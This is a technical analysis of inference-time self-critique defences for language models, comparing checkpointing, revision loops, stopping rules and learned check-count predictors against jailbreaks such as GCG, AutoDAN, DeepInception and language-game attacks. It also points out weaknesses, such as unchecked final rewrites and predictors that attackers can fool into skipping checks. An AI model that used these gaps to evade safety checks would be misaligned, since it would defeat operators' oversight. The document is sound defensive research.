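How much each added checkpoint helps depends heavily on the attack. The table gives attack success rates from Phan and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where N is the number of checkpoints, spaced 32 tokens apart. "No limit" means at most 16 checks. The last column is the first check's share of the total fall in attack success rate. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in another scenario, and DeepInception uses authoritative framing and hypnotic language.

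| Test | No checks | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | No limit | First check's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful opening prefilled | 77.5% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 93% |
| GCG | 73.9% | 33.8% | 28.5% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% | 69% |
| DeepInception | 86.6% | 67.6% | 55.1% | 38.7% | 32.7% | 29.1% | 33% |
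| ReNeLLM | 80.5% | 65.8% | 51.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 23.9% | 26% |
| PAIR | 28.6% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 24.5% | 22.4% | 18.4% | 20% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% | 92.3% | 91.4% | 80.6% | 70.7% | 60.5% | 11% |
| Language game | 88.6% | 85.2% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 60.3% | 46.2% | 8% |

On HEx-PHI and AutoDAN, the first check provides nearly all of the benefit, much like the first revision round. On the language-game attack, the first check has almost no effect, and no plateau appears. The benefit seems to accelerate in the later columns because N doubles from one column to the next. The rate falls by 3.4 percentage points with the first check, 3.3 with the second, 4.0 with each of the third and fourth, and 3.4 with each of the next four. The decline then slows to about 1.8 points for each of up to eight further checks.

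Phan and colleagues describe the gain from removing the limit as marginal and suggest diminishing returns beyond eight checks. That is true of HEx-PHI, but on Llama, going from eight checks to no limit lowered the rate for language-game attacks by another 14 percentage points, for CodeChameleon by 10 and for GCG by 9. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language-game rate was 95.8% without checks, 91.6% with eight and 84.8% with no limit, so more than 60% of the total improvement came after the eighth check.

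GCG on Llama also shows why a flat stretch is weak evidence of saturation. The rate fell by only 3.4 percentage points between two checks and eight, but fell by more when further checks were added. A later check covers additional text, which may contain the first clearly harmful sentence.

Adding rounds doesn't reduce compliance with language-game attacks slowly on every model. The untuned base version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 99.6% of these attacks with no checks, 11.4% after one check, and 1.3% with no limit on the number of checks. One possible reason is that a base model follows the game's rules less faithfully and writes harmful text more openly. Another is that it flags drafts more readily in general. The attack results don't distinguish between these explanations.

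### A simple model of catching harm

How fast should the success rate fall if all checks were equally good? The following calculation is an illustration, with numbers from the table. Suppose that every check catches the same share c of the harmful answers that reach it, independently of what earlier checks found. Then

rate after N checks = rate without checks × (1 − c)^N

On HEx-PHI, one check reduces Llama's rate of harmful answers from 77.5% to 11.1%, so c is about 86%. Two checks reduce the rate to 9.9%, and four reduce it to 7.3%. The second check caught only about one in nine of the harmful answers that had passed the first. If each check caught 86% of what remained, two checks would leave 1.6% and four would leave 0.03%.

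The checks are therefore far from independent on this test. An answer that passes at token 32 is a different sort of answer from one that fails there, typically one whose harm the model doesn't recognise or expresses only mildly. A better description has a floor of cases that the critic never catches and a remainder that shrinks with each check. For N of 1 or more, these values roughly match the results:

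rate after N checks = 5.8% + 5.3% × 0.7^(N − 1)

The formula gives 9.5% for two checks, 7.6% for four, 6.2% for eight and 5.8% for sixteen, all within about 0.4 percentage points of the measured rates. This doesn't confirm the model, because a formula with three adjustable numbers should fit five measurements closely. Cases that ranged in difficulty from easy to nearly impossible would produce much the same curve.

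The floor is more obvious for the base model on AdvBench. One check reduced the rate of harmful answers from 96.2% to 16.8%, but removing the limit, which allowed fifteen more checks, reduced it only to 16.2%. If the checks had been independent, two would have reduced it to 2.9%. Disagreement about what counts as harm may account for part of any such floor, as with the advice on retirement accounts.

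The language-game attack fits the independent model surprisingly well. The first check caught 3.9% of harmful answers. If every later check did the same, the rate would be 81.9% after two checks (measured 81.9%), 75.7% after four (measured 73.9%), 64.7% after eight (measured 60.3%) and 47.2% after sixteen (measured 46.2%). The checks needn't be independent to produce this pattern. It would also appear if the harm began at a different point in each answer, because a steady share of answers would become recognisable with each new stretch of text.

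An operator could find out which explanation is right by recording which check flags each answer and having people mark where the harm begins. If most flags come soon after that point, the critic is good and there have to be enough checks to cover the whole answer. If harmful text typically passes several checks before it is flagged, the critic is weak on this kind of text, and moving the threshold may help more than adding checks.

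### Larger models

The other Qwen models tested by Phan and colleagues follow the same pattern on HEx-PHI:

| Model | No checks | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 34.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 37.9% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

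The first check accounts for 91%, 96% and 97% of the total fall respectively. Phan and colleagues say the benefit saturates at four to eight checks for the 32-billion-parameter model, but on this test all the checks after the first lower its rate by only 0.8 percentage points. With no limit on checks, the smallest of the three models has the lowest rate, so larger models don't reach a lower minimum.

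On the 14-billion-parameter model, later checks again mattered more for indirect attacks. CodeChameleon's success rate fell from 74.6% to 56.4% with one check, 37.4% with eight and 31.5% with no limit. DeepInception's fell from 72.6% to 24.0% with one check and 5.3% with no limit. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, one check cut DeepInception's success rate from 88.7% to 3.4%, so the number of checks that suits one model may be wrong for another from the same family.

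Phan and colleagues could run only four of the eight attack methods on the largest model because of memory limits. They could not test CodeChameleon or DeepInception, where results would have been most interesting. The checks reduced GCG from 35.5% to below 1% and AutoDAN to zero. PAIR fell only from 25.5% to 21.4%, and going from eight checks to no limit made no difference.

### What three seeds can establish

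Adding checks does not always lower the attack success rate. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful compliance, succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% of the time without checks. The rate fell to 14.4%, 11.8%, 9.2% and 1.7% with one, two, four and eight checks, but rose to 8.4% with no limit. The 14-billion-parameter model showed no such rise, with a rate of 4.7% at eight checks and 4.2% with no limit.

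The extra checks are unlikely to have caused this increase. Under greedy decoding, the runs with eight checks and with no limit should be identical up to token 256. The later checks could raise the rate only if they interrupted answers that would have ended safely and the model then wrote something harmful. That may happen occasionally, but it would have to happen in at least 6.7% of all attacks to explain the increase. A difference between runs or an error in one of the two figures seems more likely. Either way, the 1.7% figure is a poor basis for setting N to 8.

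Phan and colleagues averaged each result over three random seeds, which are starting values for the software's random choices. Averaging reduces the effect of those choices, but greedy decoding leaves few of them. All three runs also use the same 330 requests. They therefore give much less information than one run on 990 different requests, and they can't show how the defence would do on requests outside the collection.

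The number of requests is the main limit on precision. If the requests were a random sample, a measured rate of 9.9% on 330 of them would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Comparisons between two values of N are more precise because both use the same requests, so only requests whose outcome changes affect the difference. Between two checks and four, Llama's rate on HEx-PHI fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about nine requests. If nine requests changed from harmful to safe and none changed back, chance alone would move all nine in the same direction only once in 256 times. Between eight checks and no limit, the difference is about two requests, which chance would often produce. A firm test would need the outcome for each request, because the averages don't show how many changed in each direction.

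Some of the attack tests are probably even smaller. The success rates for PAIR on Llama match 14, 13, 13, 12, 11 and 9 successes out of 49. If the test did use 49 attacks, the first check stopped one and the second stopped none.

Three seeds are enough to detect the large effects, such as the fall from 77.5% to 11.1% at the first check on HEx-PHI or the steady decline under the language-game attack, but too few to choose between four and eight checks on tests where the rates differ by less than a percentage point.

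## Fixing the number of rounds or stopping after each one

The simplest policy is to run the same number of checks on every request. An operator can't choose that number from the attack success rate alone, because each extra check adds computation to every request but can help only with harmful ones.

### When another check pays

Suppose a share a of all requests is harmful, an extra check lowers the attack success rate by d, one harmful output does damage worth L, and the check costs c per request. The check is worth running if

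a × d × L > c, or equivalently L / c > 1 / (a × d)

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even point. The extra check is worthwhile only if a harmful output would do more damage than this, measured in multiples of the cost of one check.

In the tests by Phan and colleagues, prefilled HEx-PHI attacks against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 77.5% of the time with no check, 11.1% with one and 9.9% with two. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful and succeeded at these rates, the first check would prevent about 66 harmful outputs and the second about 1.2. Each round would require 100,000 checks, so the break-even point would rise from the cost of about 1,500 checks per harmful output to the cost of roughly 80,000. At a hundredth of a cent per check, the first round would break even if a harmful output did 15 cents' worth of damage, and the second if it did about eight dollars'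 worth.

The computation a check needs depends on its design. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with instructions hidden in documents that a model retrieves, describes a self-reflection check that takes one additional model call, with about 200 tokens of instructions on top of the text under review. A checkpoint needs much less computation. In the example, both checks also use the same amount of computation, although the second may have to read twice as much.

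Other assumptions affect the break-even point more. The share of harmful requests is invented, and halving it doubles the break-even point. The kind of attack has a far larger effect. Without any attack or defence, the same Llama model gave harmful answers to only 0.83% of AdvBench requests. If it answered all harmful requests harmfully at that rate, even a perfect first check would prevent less than one harmful output per 100,000 requests, and the break-even point would be about 120,000.

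The inequality also leaves out false alarms. If the second check wrongly interrupted one harmless answer in 1,000, it would interrupt about 100 harmless answers while preventing 1.2 harmful outputs. Even if the check cost nothing to run, it would be worthwhile only if a harmful output were more than 80 times as bad as an interrupted answer. The example also assumes that each attacker asks once. An attacker who made thirty independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once against one check and a 96% chance against two, so the second check would stop hardly any persistent attackers.

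The estimate for the second check is also imprecise, because 1.2 percentage points is only about four of the 330 requests. If four responses changed from harmful to safe and none changed back, sampling error alone would leave the break-even point anywhere between roughly 30,000 and 300,000.

The same calculation for later checks gives very different results on different attacks. The table assumes answers long enough for 16 checks, again with one harmful request in 1,000:

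| Checks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HEx-PHI: fall per check | HEx-PHI: break-even | Language game: fall per check | Language game: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 66.4 points | 1,500 | 3.4 points | 29,000 |
| 2nd | 1.2 | 80,000 | 3.3 | 30,000 |
| 3rd and 4th | 1.3 | 80,000 | 4.0 | 25,000 |
| 5th to 8th | 0.2 | 600,000 | 3.4 | 29,000 |
| 9th to 16th | 0.1 | 1,100,000 | 1.8 | 57,000 |

An operator who adds checks one at a time and stops at the first one that isn't worthwhile can stop too soon. If preventing one harmful output were worth running 28,000 checks, the first check against the language game wouldn't be worthwhile, but the first four together would be, because their average break-even point is about 27,000 checks. It is safer to compare the total benefit of each possible number of checks with the total resources it uses.

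### Stopping at the first answer judged harmless

With a fixed number of rounds, an answer that was safe from the start is revised as many times as one that needed repair. Kim and colleagues tested their loop on jailbreaks and instead ended it as soon as the cost model scored an answer as harmless.

They don't report how much computation this saved, but it can be estimated from their attack success rates, because an answer enters a revision round only if it still scores as harmful. With a limit of four rounds, Zephyr-7B-beta averaged 0.797 + 0.053 + 0.029 + 0.021 = 0.90 rounds per attack, and Starling-LM-7B-alpha averaged 0.77. Running all four rounds every time would have taken more than four times as many. Raising Zephyr's limit from four to ten would add only about 0.1 rounds per attack, because so few answers still score as harmful by then. The saving would be larger on ordinary traffic.

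The rule also protects answers that have already passed from further rewriting. The average helpfulness score rose slightly between the first round and the tenth, from 5.202 to 5.260 for Starling and from 6.051 to 6.118 for Zephyr. Helpfulness fell in the Constitutional AI experiments, where every answer went through every rewrite.

The published algorithm's weak point is that it returns the last permitted rewrite to the user unchecked, because the cost model scores the answer only at the start of each round. After four rounds, about 50 of Zephyr's 2,623 answers still scored as harmful, and the algorithm would return all of them.

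### Stopping when the model confirms its answer

The choice of when to stop can also be left to the model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models*, combined three stopping rules in one loop. They tested the loop only on reasoning questions, so the paper has no results on harmful outputs.

1. The model answers the question.
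2. If the operator has set a confidence threshold and the model states a confidence at or above it, the software returns the answer.
3. Otherwise the model critiques its answer. If the critique is the single word "CONFIRMED", the software returns the answer.
4. If the critique proposes a change, the revised answer goes back to step 2, until the loop reaches a maximum depth.

The table gives results for deepseek-v4-flash with a maximum depth of three and no confidence threshold. The model answered 500 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and BBH (Big-Bench Hard, which tests multi-step logic and judgement). The last column compares the loop with three full generations per question.

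| Test | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, loop | Ended by confirmation | Tokens, one answer | Tokens, loop | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 97.8% | 88% | 541 | 993 | 39% |
| MATH | 26.2% | 40.4% | 82% | 886 | 2,271 | 15% |
| BBH | 73.8% | 74.0% | 84% | about 890 | about 1,050 | about 60% |

These savings are relative to an alternative that uses many tokens. The loop still used between 18% and 156% more tokens than a single answer, and it barely improved results on BBH. The saving on MATH is also uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives about 1,050 tokens per question for the whole method. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which showed no real gain on BBH but rose from 31.6% to 43.2% on MATH.

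To test the confirmations, Yu and colleagues compared the first critique on each BBH question with the correct answer. The model confirmed a correct answer in 68% of cases and a wrong one in 16%. It proposed changes to a correct answer in 6% and to a wrong one in 10%. They count the 68% and the 10% as accurate judgements, 78% in total, and describe the signal as calibrated. But a critic that confirmed every answer would have been right 74% of the time, and the model confirmed 16 of every 26 wrong answers.

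Stated confidence was even less useful. The model rated its confidence in its first answer at 90 or more out of 100 on all 100 BBH questions in this test. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore ended the loop before any critique took place, which is the only reason it saved 51% of the calls. The finding may not apply to the harm probability at a checkpoint, which does vary between drafts.

The maximum depth made little difference to accuracy on 100 BBH questions, which was 74% at depths one, two and three and 73% at depth four. With the maximum set to three or four, the loop averaged about 2.1 steps, so it rarely reached the limit.

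### Accepting, revising or refusing

*SafeBehavior* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score and allows at most one revision round. It too was tested on harmful outputs, using five kinds of jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

1. The model summarises the request. If the intent is clearly harmful, the software refuses before the model writes an answer.
2. Otherwise the model answers, summarises its answer and gives it a harm score between 0 and 1.
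3. The user receives the answer if the score is below 0.3 and a refusal if it is above 0.7. In between, the model rewrites the answer, and the user receives the rewrite without another check.

The scoring prompt allows only scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so with these thresholds the model revises only answers that score exactly 0.5. The lower threshold can take any value above 0.25 and up to 0.5, with the upper one moving to match, without changing any decision. That may partly explain why attack success in the paper barely changed with the threshold.

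Without a defence, four of the attacks succeeded between 16% and 84% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. SafeBehavior reduced their success rates to zero. The success rate of the fifth, Papillon, which generates and mutates its prompts automatically, fell from 34% to 5% on Qwen and from 24% to 8% on Mistral. The paper reports no false positives. If that result comes from its 150 borderline but permissible requests, the true rate could still be about 2%.

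Revision seems to have contributed little to these results. When the researchers removed it and kept the two judgements, 1% of Papillon attacks succeeded and none of the others did. Revision is meant to keep borderline answers useful, but the paper doesn't measure how useful the rewrites were.

Early refusal saves time mainly on attacks. Under two of the five attacks, SafeBehavior was the fastest defence compared, because step 1 refused most of the malicious prompts. It was slower on Qwen under an attack with long prompts, which more often reached the later steps. A harmless request has to pass both judgements before the user sees anything, so if 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, early refusal saves computation on only one.

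### Why a poor critic looks economical

All of these rules end the loop when the critic finds nothing wrong, so a critic that misses harm also reduces computation. Suppose 80% of the drafts written under attack are harmful, and one rewrite always repairs a flagged draft. A critic that misses 5% of harmful drafts sends 76% of all drafts to revision and leaves 4% of the answers harmful. A critic that misses half of them sends 40% to revision and leaves 40% harmful, which is about half as many rewrites and ten times as many harmful answers. If each critic also grades its own results, the measured attack success rate is zero in both cases.

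The MATH results of Yu and colleagues show a similar pattern. The model ended the loop by confirming its answer on 82% of the questions, but only 40.4% of the final answers were correct. It therefore confirmed an answer that the grader marked wrong on at least 41.6% of the questions. On GSM8K, nearly all the final answers were right, yet confirmation was only six percentage points more common.

Grading errors could explain part of this, because 26.2% is low for a recent model's first answers on MATH. In *GraphEvoResearcher*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) measured 68% for another DeepSeek model on 50 MATH questions.

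Their paper also gives a reason not to rely on a model to report its own doubts. They had the model label any contradiction between its reasoning steps. On 100 questions that require combining several passages, it labelled a contradiction on four, and it changed its answer on six others without labelling any. Comparing successive answers would have revealed those changes with almost no extra computation. Nobody has tested this comparison as a stopping signal for harm, and it would not catch a model that repeats the same harmful answer.

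### Separate critics, minimum rounds and refusal at the limit

A separate critic helps if it catches harmful drafts that the first one misses. If two critics each miss 10% of harmful drafts independently, and the loop ends only when both accept, 1% of harmful drafts get past both. In practice their errors overlap more than independent errors would, so the true figure is higher. Either critic can also reject a harmless draft.

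*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) provides some evidence for an outside check. It measured how often contaminated content got through in systems that use tools. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 75% both without a defence and when the model verified its own output, but 25% with an external pattern-matching filter. With Claude Sonnet 4, self-verification raised the rate from 70% to 80%. Contamination may be easier to detect by pattern matching than harm is, so the filter's advantage may not be as large for harmful outputs.

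A minimum number of rounds prevents one mistaken approval from ending the process. This minimum is essential for checkpoints, because each later checkpoint covers new text. Stopping after the first harmless verdict would lose most of the improvement against the language-game attack on Llama, because nearly all of it came from later checks.

A minimum number of rounds is harder to justify for finished answers. Asking the same critic the same question again gains little, so the compulsory round needs a different question or critic. The earlier approval may also do harm if it stays in the conversation. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove for a simplified model of reasoning that positive feedback on a wrong step lowers the chance of a correct solution. Removing the earlier approval before asking again would be a sensible precaution.

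Refusing at the round limit handles the opposite case, in which the critic keeps finding harm and the rewrites fail to remove it. Scoring the answer again after the last rewrite, and returning a fixed refusal if the score is above zero, would have stopped the roughly 50 Zephyr answers that the cost model still flagged after four rounds. However, this also replaces a harmless answer with a refusal if the critic repeatedly misjudges it, and it doesn't stop harm that the critic never detects.

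Wolf and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to replace the refusal with many more attempts. In their model, repeated attempts help greatly if the critic finds the earliest mistake, because the next attempt can avoid everything that follows from it. If the critic finds only mistakes in the second half of an n-step solution, the chance of a correct first step stays the same for about 2^(n/2) attempts, or about 1,024 for a 20-step solution. Their theory and experiments concern reasoning, but a jailbreak resembles the second case when the critic objects to a late detail and each rewrite keeps the compliant opening.

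### Damage from unnecessary rounds

Compulsory rounds can also make good answers worse. Liu and colleagues tested this with deepseek-chat on 50 GSM8K questions. The model got 96% right when it answered, critiqued and revised in a single call, but 88% when a second call always critiqued and revised the first call's answer. Liu and colleagues included the two-call version to test whether an extra call would help by itself, because their main method also used two calls per question. They observed that the second call had turned several correct first answers into wrong ones.

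The gap between 96% and 88% is only four questions, and the paper doesn't report a paired test for it. Even if four questions changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Both arrangements include one critique, so the experiment compares two ways of organising a round rather than one round with two. Both did better than answering with no critique, which scored 76%. On the other two collections, the second call made little difference. Scores were 80% under both arrangements on MATH and fell from 80% to 78% on BBH.

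Yu and colleagues found a similar small loss on 500 BBH questions. Revision to a fixed depth of three scored 71.2%, compared with 73.8% for a single answer and 74.0% for the loop that could stop on confirmation. These differences are also within the margin of error, and the two papers share several authors, so their results are not independent. On GSM8K and MATH, revision to a fixed depth did better than a single answer but worse than the loop with early stopping.

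Extra steps don't always make answers worse. Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that continues until a score for the structure of the model's reasoning stops changing. They compared it with a simpler rule on 125 questions, reusing the same model outputs so that only the stopping rule differed. The model took about 60% to 70% more steps on average under the structure-based rule, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

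In a safety defence, the damage from compulsory rounds depends heavily on the revision prompt. Kim and colleagues' prompt requires the answer to open with a refusal, so even one compulsory round on every request would turn recipes and homework help into refusals. A gentler prompt would do less damage, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, 999 of every 1,000 compulsory rewrites would still be of answers to harmless requests. Compulsory rounds are therefore easier to justify if the operator can tell in advance which requests are risky.

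## Predicting the number of rounds before the answer is written

Phan and colleagues use a small network to estimate in advance how many checkpoints each request needs. The predictor, a plain three-layer neural network, takes the language model's hidden state for the request (4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) and outputs a count. The software then runs exactly that many checkpoints. The predictor is tiny compared with the language model, so running it takes almost no time, but each language model needs a predictor trained for it.

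The paper describes the predictor in two ways. In the method section, it uses only the hidden state for the prompt and assigns no checks to a harmless request. In the introduction, it also uses the first few generated tokens, and a harmless request might get one final check. The difference matters for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, because a predictor that uses only the prompt has no access to that text.

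### What the predictor learns to predict

The target is the smallest number of checks that makes the text safe:

n\*(x) = min { n ∈ {0, 1, …, N_max} : R(n, x) = 1 }, with n\*(x) = 0 for harmless requests

R(n, x) is 1 if the text generated for request x is safe after n checks, and 0 otherwise. Training on m examples minimises the mean squared error between the predicted count n̂ and the target:

loss = (1/m) · Σ (n̂(xᵢ) − n\*(xᵢ))²

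The openly harmful requests come from MaliciousInstruct, the jailbreaks from AutoDAN and GCG, and the harmless questions from GPQA and GSM8K. Phan and colleagues label each request by simulating the defence and recording the number of the first check that raises a flag.

This label differs slightly from the quantity in the definition. Suppose check 3 flags a draft, the model rewrites the last stretch in an equally harmful way, check 4 flags it again, and the next attempt is fine. The simulation records 3, although the text only becomes safe after four checks. A predictor that had learned this label would allow only three checks, so the last one would flag the first harmful draft and the rewrite would go unchecked. The label and the definition agree if the software refuses at the first flag.

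A harmful answer that no check flags is a bigger problem, because the simulation then produces no number at all. The attack results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggest how often this happens. The table divides the attacks that succeed without checks according to how many checks it takes to stop them, as a rough guide to the labels:

| Check that stops the attack | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 94% | 54% |
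| 2nd | 4% | 7% |
| 3rd or 4th | 2% | 3% |
| 5th to 8th | 0% | 2% |
| 9th to 16th | 0% | 13% |
| None | 0% | 21% |

The paper doesn't specify a label for the last row. One could argue for zero, since checks that never raise a flag are wasted. *SafeRoute* (2025), which chooses between a small and a large safety classifier, similarly counts an input as hard only if the small one gets it wrong and the large one gets it right. But a label of zero would teach the predictor to skip checks on similar attacks that the critic could have caught. The maximum would be safer, though it would use the most computation on attacks the critic can't detect.

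A zero would also mix these answers with refusals, which should raise no flags either. Labels from an outside judge would separate the two. *ForeSight* (2026) uses labels from an external evaluator that reads each finished answer. Its task is related: predicting whether the whole answer will be harmful from the hidden states after the first generated token.

### Why one check too few is worse than one too many

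Squared error penalises predictions of 2 and 4 equally when the right number is 3, but predicting 2 is worse. The software then stops just before the check that would have flagged the harmful answer, so the first two checks achieve nothing and the user receives that answer. Predicting 4 allows one extra check, which takes little computation and doesn't run if the software refuses at the third.

Squared error also pulls predictions towards an average that may not be the right number of checks for any answer. If the network couldn't distinguish between the successful GCG attacks in the table, and the maximum was 16 checks, it would predict their average label. That average is about 2.5 if never-flagged answers are labelled zero and about 5.9 if they are labelled 16. Three checks would stop at most 64% of these attacks and six at most 66%, compared with 61% for two. The software would need at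 least nine checks to reach the next large group.

A more suitable loss would add the compute used by one check for each unnecessary check, and the full damage of a harmful output for any prediction below n\*. That damage differs between requests, and the number of rounds alone doesn't capture it. *RADE* (2026) makes a related point about routers that send easy requests down a path that uses less compute. It argues that such a router is also a safety policy, so its decisions should depend on whether a request is high-consequence as well as whether it is difficult.

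### The reported gain

Phan and colleagues compared the predictor with fixed numbers of checks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the predictor gave an attack success rate of 8% in 4,000 seconds of running time, while one fixed check gave 10% in 4,822 seconds. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictor got the rate below 3% in 2,752 seconds, while two fixed checks took about 4,220 seconds to reach the same level. The predictor therefore took 17% less time on Llama and 35% less on Qwen. Phan and colleagues call this trade-off strictly superior.

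The attack success rate and running time in each result come from different prompts. The attack success rate is for AdvBench requests with ten tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, and the running time is for harmless chat summaries from SAMSum.

The predictor can therefore do well by telling the two collections apart. This shouldn't be hard, since one contains requests for help with crimes and the other contains chats about dinner plans. The Llama result suggests that the predictor does this. Its running time was lower than with one check per summary, so it must have left many summaries unchecked. Its attack success rate was also lower than with one check per attack, so it probably gave some attacks more than one. A network that gave no checks to summaries and several to everything else would produce the same pattern without having learned the right number of checks.

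### The missing control

Phan and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison, with a gate that chooses only between no checks and checks until the end of the answer. They could build this gate from their existing predictor by replacing every count above zero with "no limit".

Such a gate would probably do at least as well as the predictor on their test. Removing the limit on checks should stop more attacks, and the extra time wouldn't appear in the results because the test times only summaries. The gate would be slower only on summaries where the predictor had assigned some checks, but fewer than the answer has room for. Nearly every prompt in the test is either plainly harmless or plainly an attack, so the test can hardly show whether an intermediate number of checks is useful.

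Predicting the number of rounds should help mainly with harmless requests that look risky, such as the nurse's question about a lethal dose. Suppose 5% of harmless requests look risky and each answer has room for 16 checks. The gate would run an average of 0.8 checks per harmless request, which is already fewer than running one check on everything. A predictor that gave the risky-looking requests two checks each would lower the average to 0.1 and give the critic fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, running 16 checks on each harmful request adds only 0.016 checks per request to the average. A test of the predictor therefore needs to include borderline harmless prompts, like those in XSTest, and measure both time and false alarms on them.

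Gates of this kind are easy to build. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a small network to label requests as harmful or not from the same sort of input, the final hidden state of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Other systems already skip their safety measures when a request seems safe. *HiRoute* (2026) omits its safety prompts if the estimated probability that the request is safe exceeds a threshold, and *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) trains its router to choose a "null route" that bypasses all the specialised safety classifiers.

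### Other budgets learned for each input

Independent evidence on the predictor is scarce. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) re-implemented Progressive Self-Reflection for its comparisons, but allowed up to four checks on every prompt instead of using the predictor to set the number.

The closest parallel concerns revision rounds. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A²Safe*, studied questions about images, using Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open model of 4 billion parameters. Their router waits until the model has written a draft, then chooses no revision, one round, or several rounds up to a maximum. It relies on four signals:

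- the risk of the image and question in combination
- the model's confidence in the evidence it has extracted
- the uncertainty of its safety verdict on the draft
- the disagreement between two parts of the system about whether the input is safe

To make the training labels, Xu and colleagues try the routes in turn and record the cheapest one that produces a valid answer. A valid answer has to be safe and of the right type (a direct answer, a limited one or a refusal), and also good enough where the question has an answer. This is close to the definition of n\* that Phan and colleagues wrote down but didn't follow in their simulation. The results, compared with two rounds on every input, were:

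| | Router | Two rounds every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average revision rounds | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| Extra tokens over a single answer | 27.8% | 86.5% |
| Safety score, explicit attacks | 99.36 | 99.41 |
| Safety score, harm from image and text combined | 95.72 | 95.88 |
| Harmless questions refused | 14.67% | 15.00% |

The router kept almost all of the safety for about a third of the extra tokens. It chose the valid route with the least computation 84.7% of the time, and 76.1% without the confidence signal. This is better evidence than Phan and colleagues have, because the comparison includes refusals of harmless questions and labels that depend on the finished answer. But both studies lack a control with only two routes. A gate that sent 37% of inputs to two rounds and the rest to none would also average 0.74 rounds, and harmless inputs mostly took the direct route here too. When Xu and colleagues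 grouped inputs by the router's score, the measured benefit of further review rose steadily from about 0.01 in the lowest group to 0.14 in the highest. This shows that the router ranks inputs sensibly, but not that it needs three routes instead of two.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests a budget with only two settings, reasoning or no reasoning. A separate model judges whether a request violates each policy on a list, and it decides for each policy whether to write out its reasoning first. The version built on Gemma4-E4B, a small open model, had an average F1 score (which combines missed violations and false alarms) of 90.3 and took 7.45 seconds on average when it chose whether to reason. It scored 89.3 in 2.64 seconds when it never reasoned, and 89.7 in 11.55 seconds when it always did. Choosing took about a third less time than always reasoning, without lowering the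 F1 score. Compared with never reasoning, it raised the score by one point but took nearly three times as long.

Unlike squared error, their training also penalises skipping necessary reasoning more than doing unnecessary reasoning. Correctly skipping the reasoning on an easy policy earns a reward of 1, while skipping it on a hard one carries a penalty of 1.5. Unnecessary reasoning on an easy policy only reduces the reward for a correct verdict from 1 to 0.8. That small reduction still matters, because reasoning can introduce errors. Late in training, it corrected the verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it and made a correct verdict wrong in about 17%. When the reward did not include a comparison of verdicts with and without reasoning, the model ended up reasoning about everything. Kazemi Rad and colleagues warn that their test policies come from the same synthetic process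 as the training data, so the savings on real policies could differ.

### When the predictor is wrong about a request

A predicted count of zero removes the defence altogether, however good the critic is. *CT0* (2026), a system for cybersecurity, gives an idea of what this can cost. A fast screen scores each request, and a slower judge takes over when the score is uncertain. On 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests, the results were:

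| | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 264 | 13 |
| Judge alone | 289 | 30 |
| Screen, then judge if uncertain | 279 | 32 |

The combination called the judge on only 129 of the 510 requests, but it detected ten fewer harmful requests than the judge alone. A request that the screen confidently scores as safe never reaches the judge.

Such mistakes become more likely when the traffic changes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that detect malicious requests from hidden states. They were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns. Phan and colleagues' harmless training examples are all exam-style questions, so their predictor could have learned to treat exam style as a sign of safety.

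The results on the prefilled AdvBench prompts and the SAMSum chats are somewhat reassuring here, because neither set was in the training data. But the AdvBench requests themselves may have been. The AutoDAN success rates on Llama match whole numbers of successes out of 520, the size of AdvBench, so those jailbreaks were probably built from AdvBench requests. If so, the prefilling test may have included requests that the predictor had already seen inside jailbreaks during training.

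An attacker can also target the predictor by wording a request so that it looks routine. The critic may still recognise harm in the answer, but only if the software runs a check. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes the same weakness in routers that send easy requests to cheaper models, and recommends basing the decision on information that the application controls, such as the type of task or account. For self-critique, that could mean setting a higher minimum number of checks for anonymous users.

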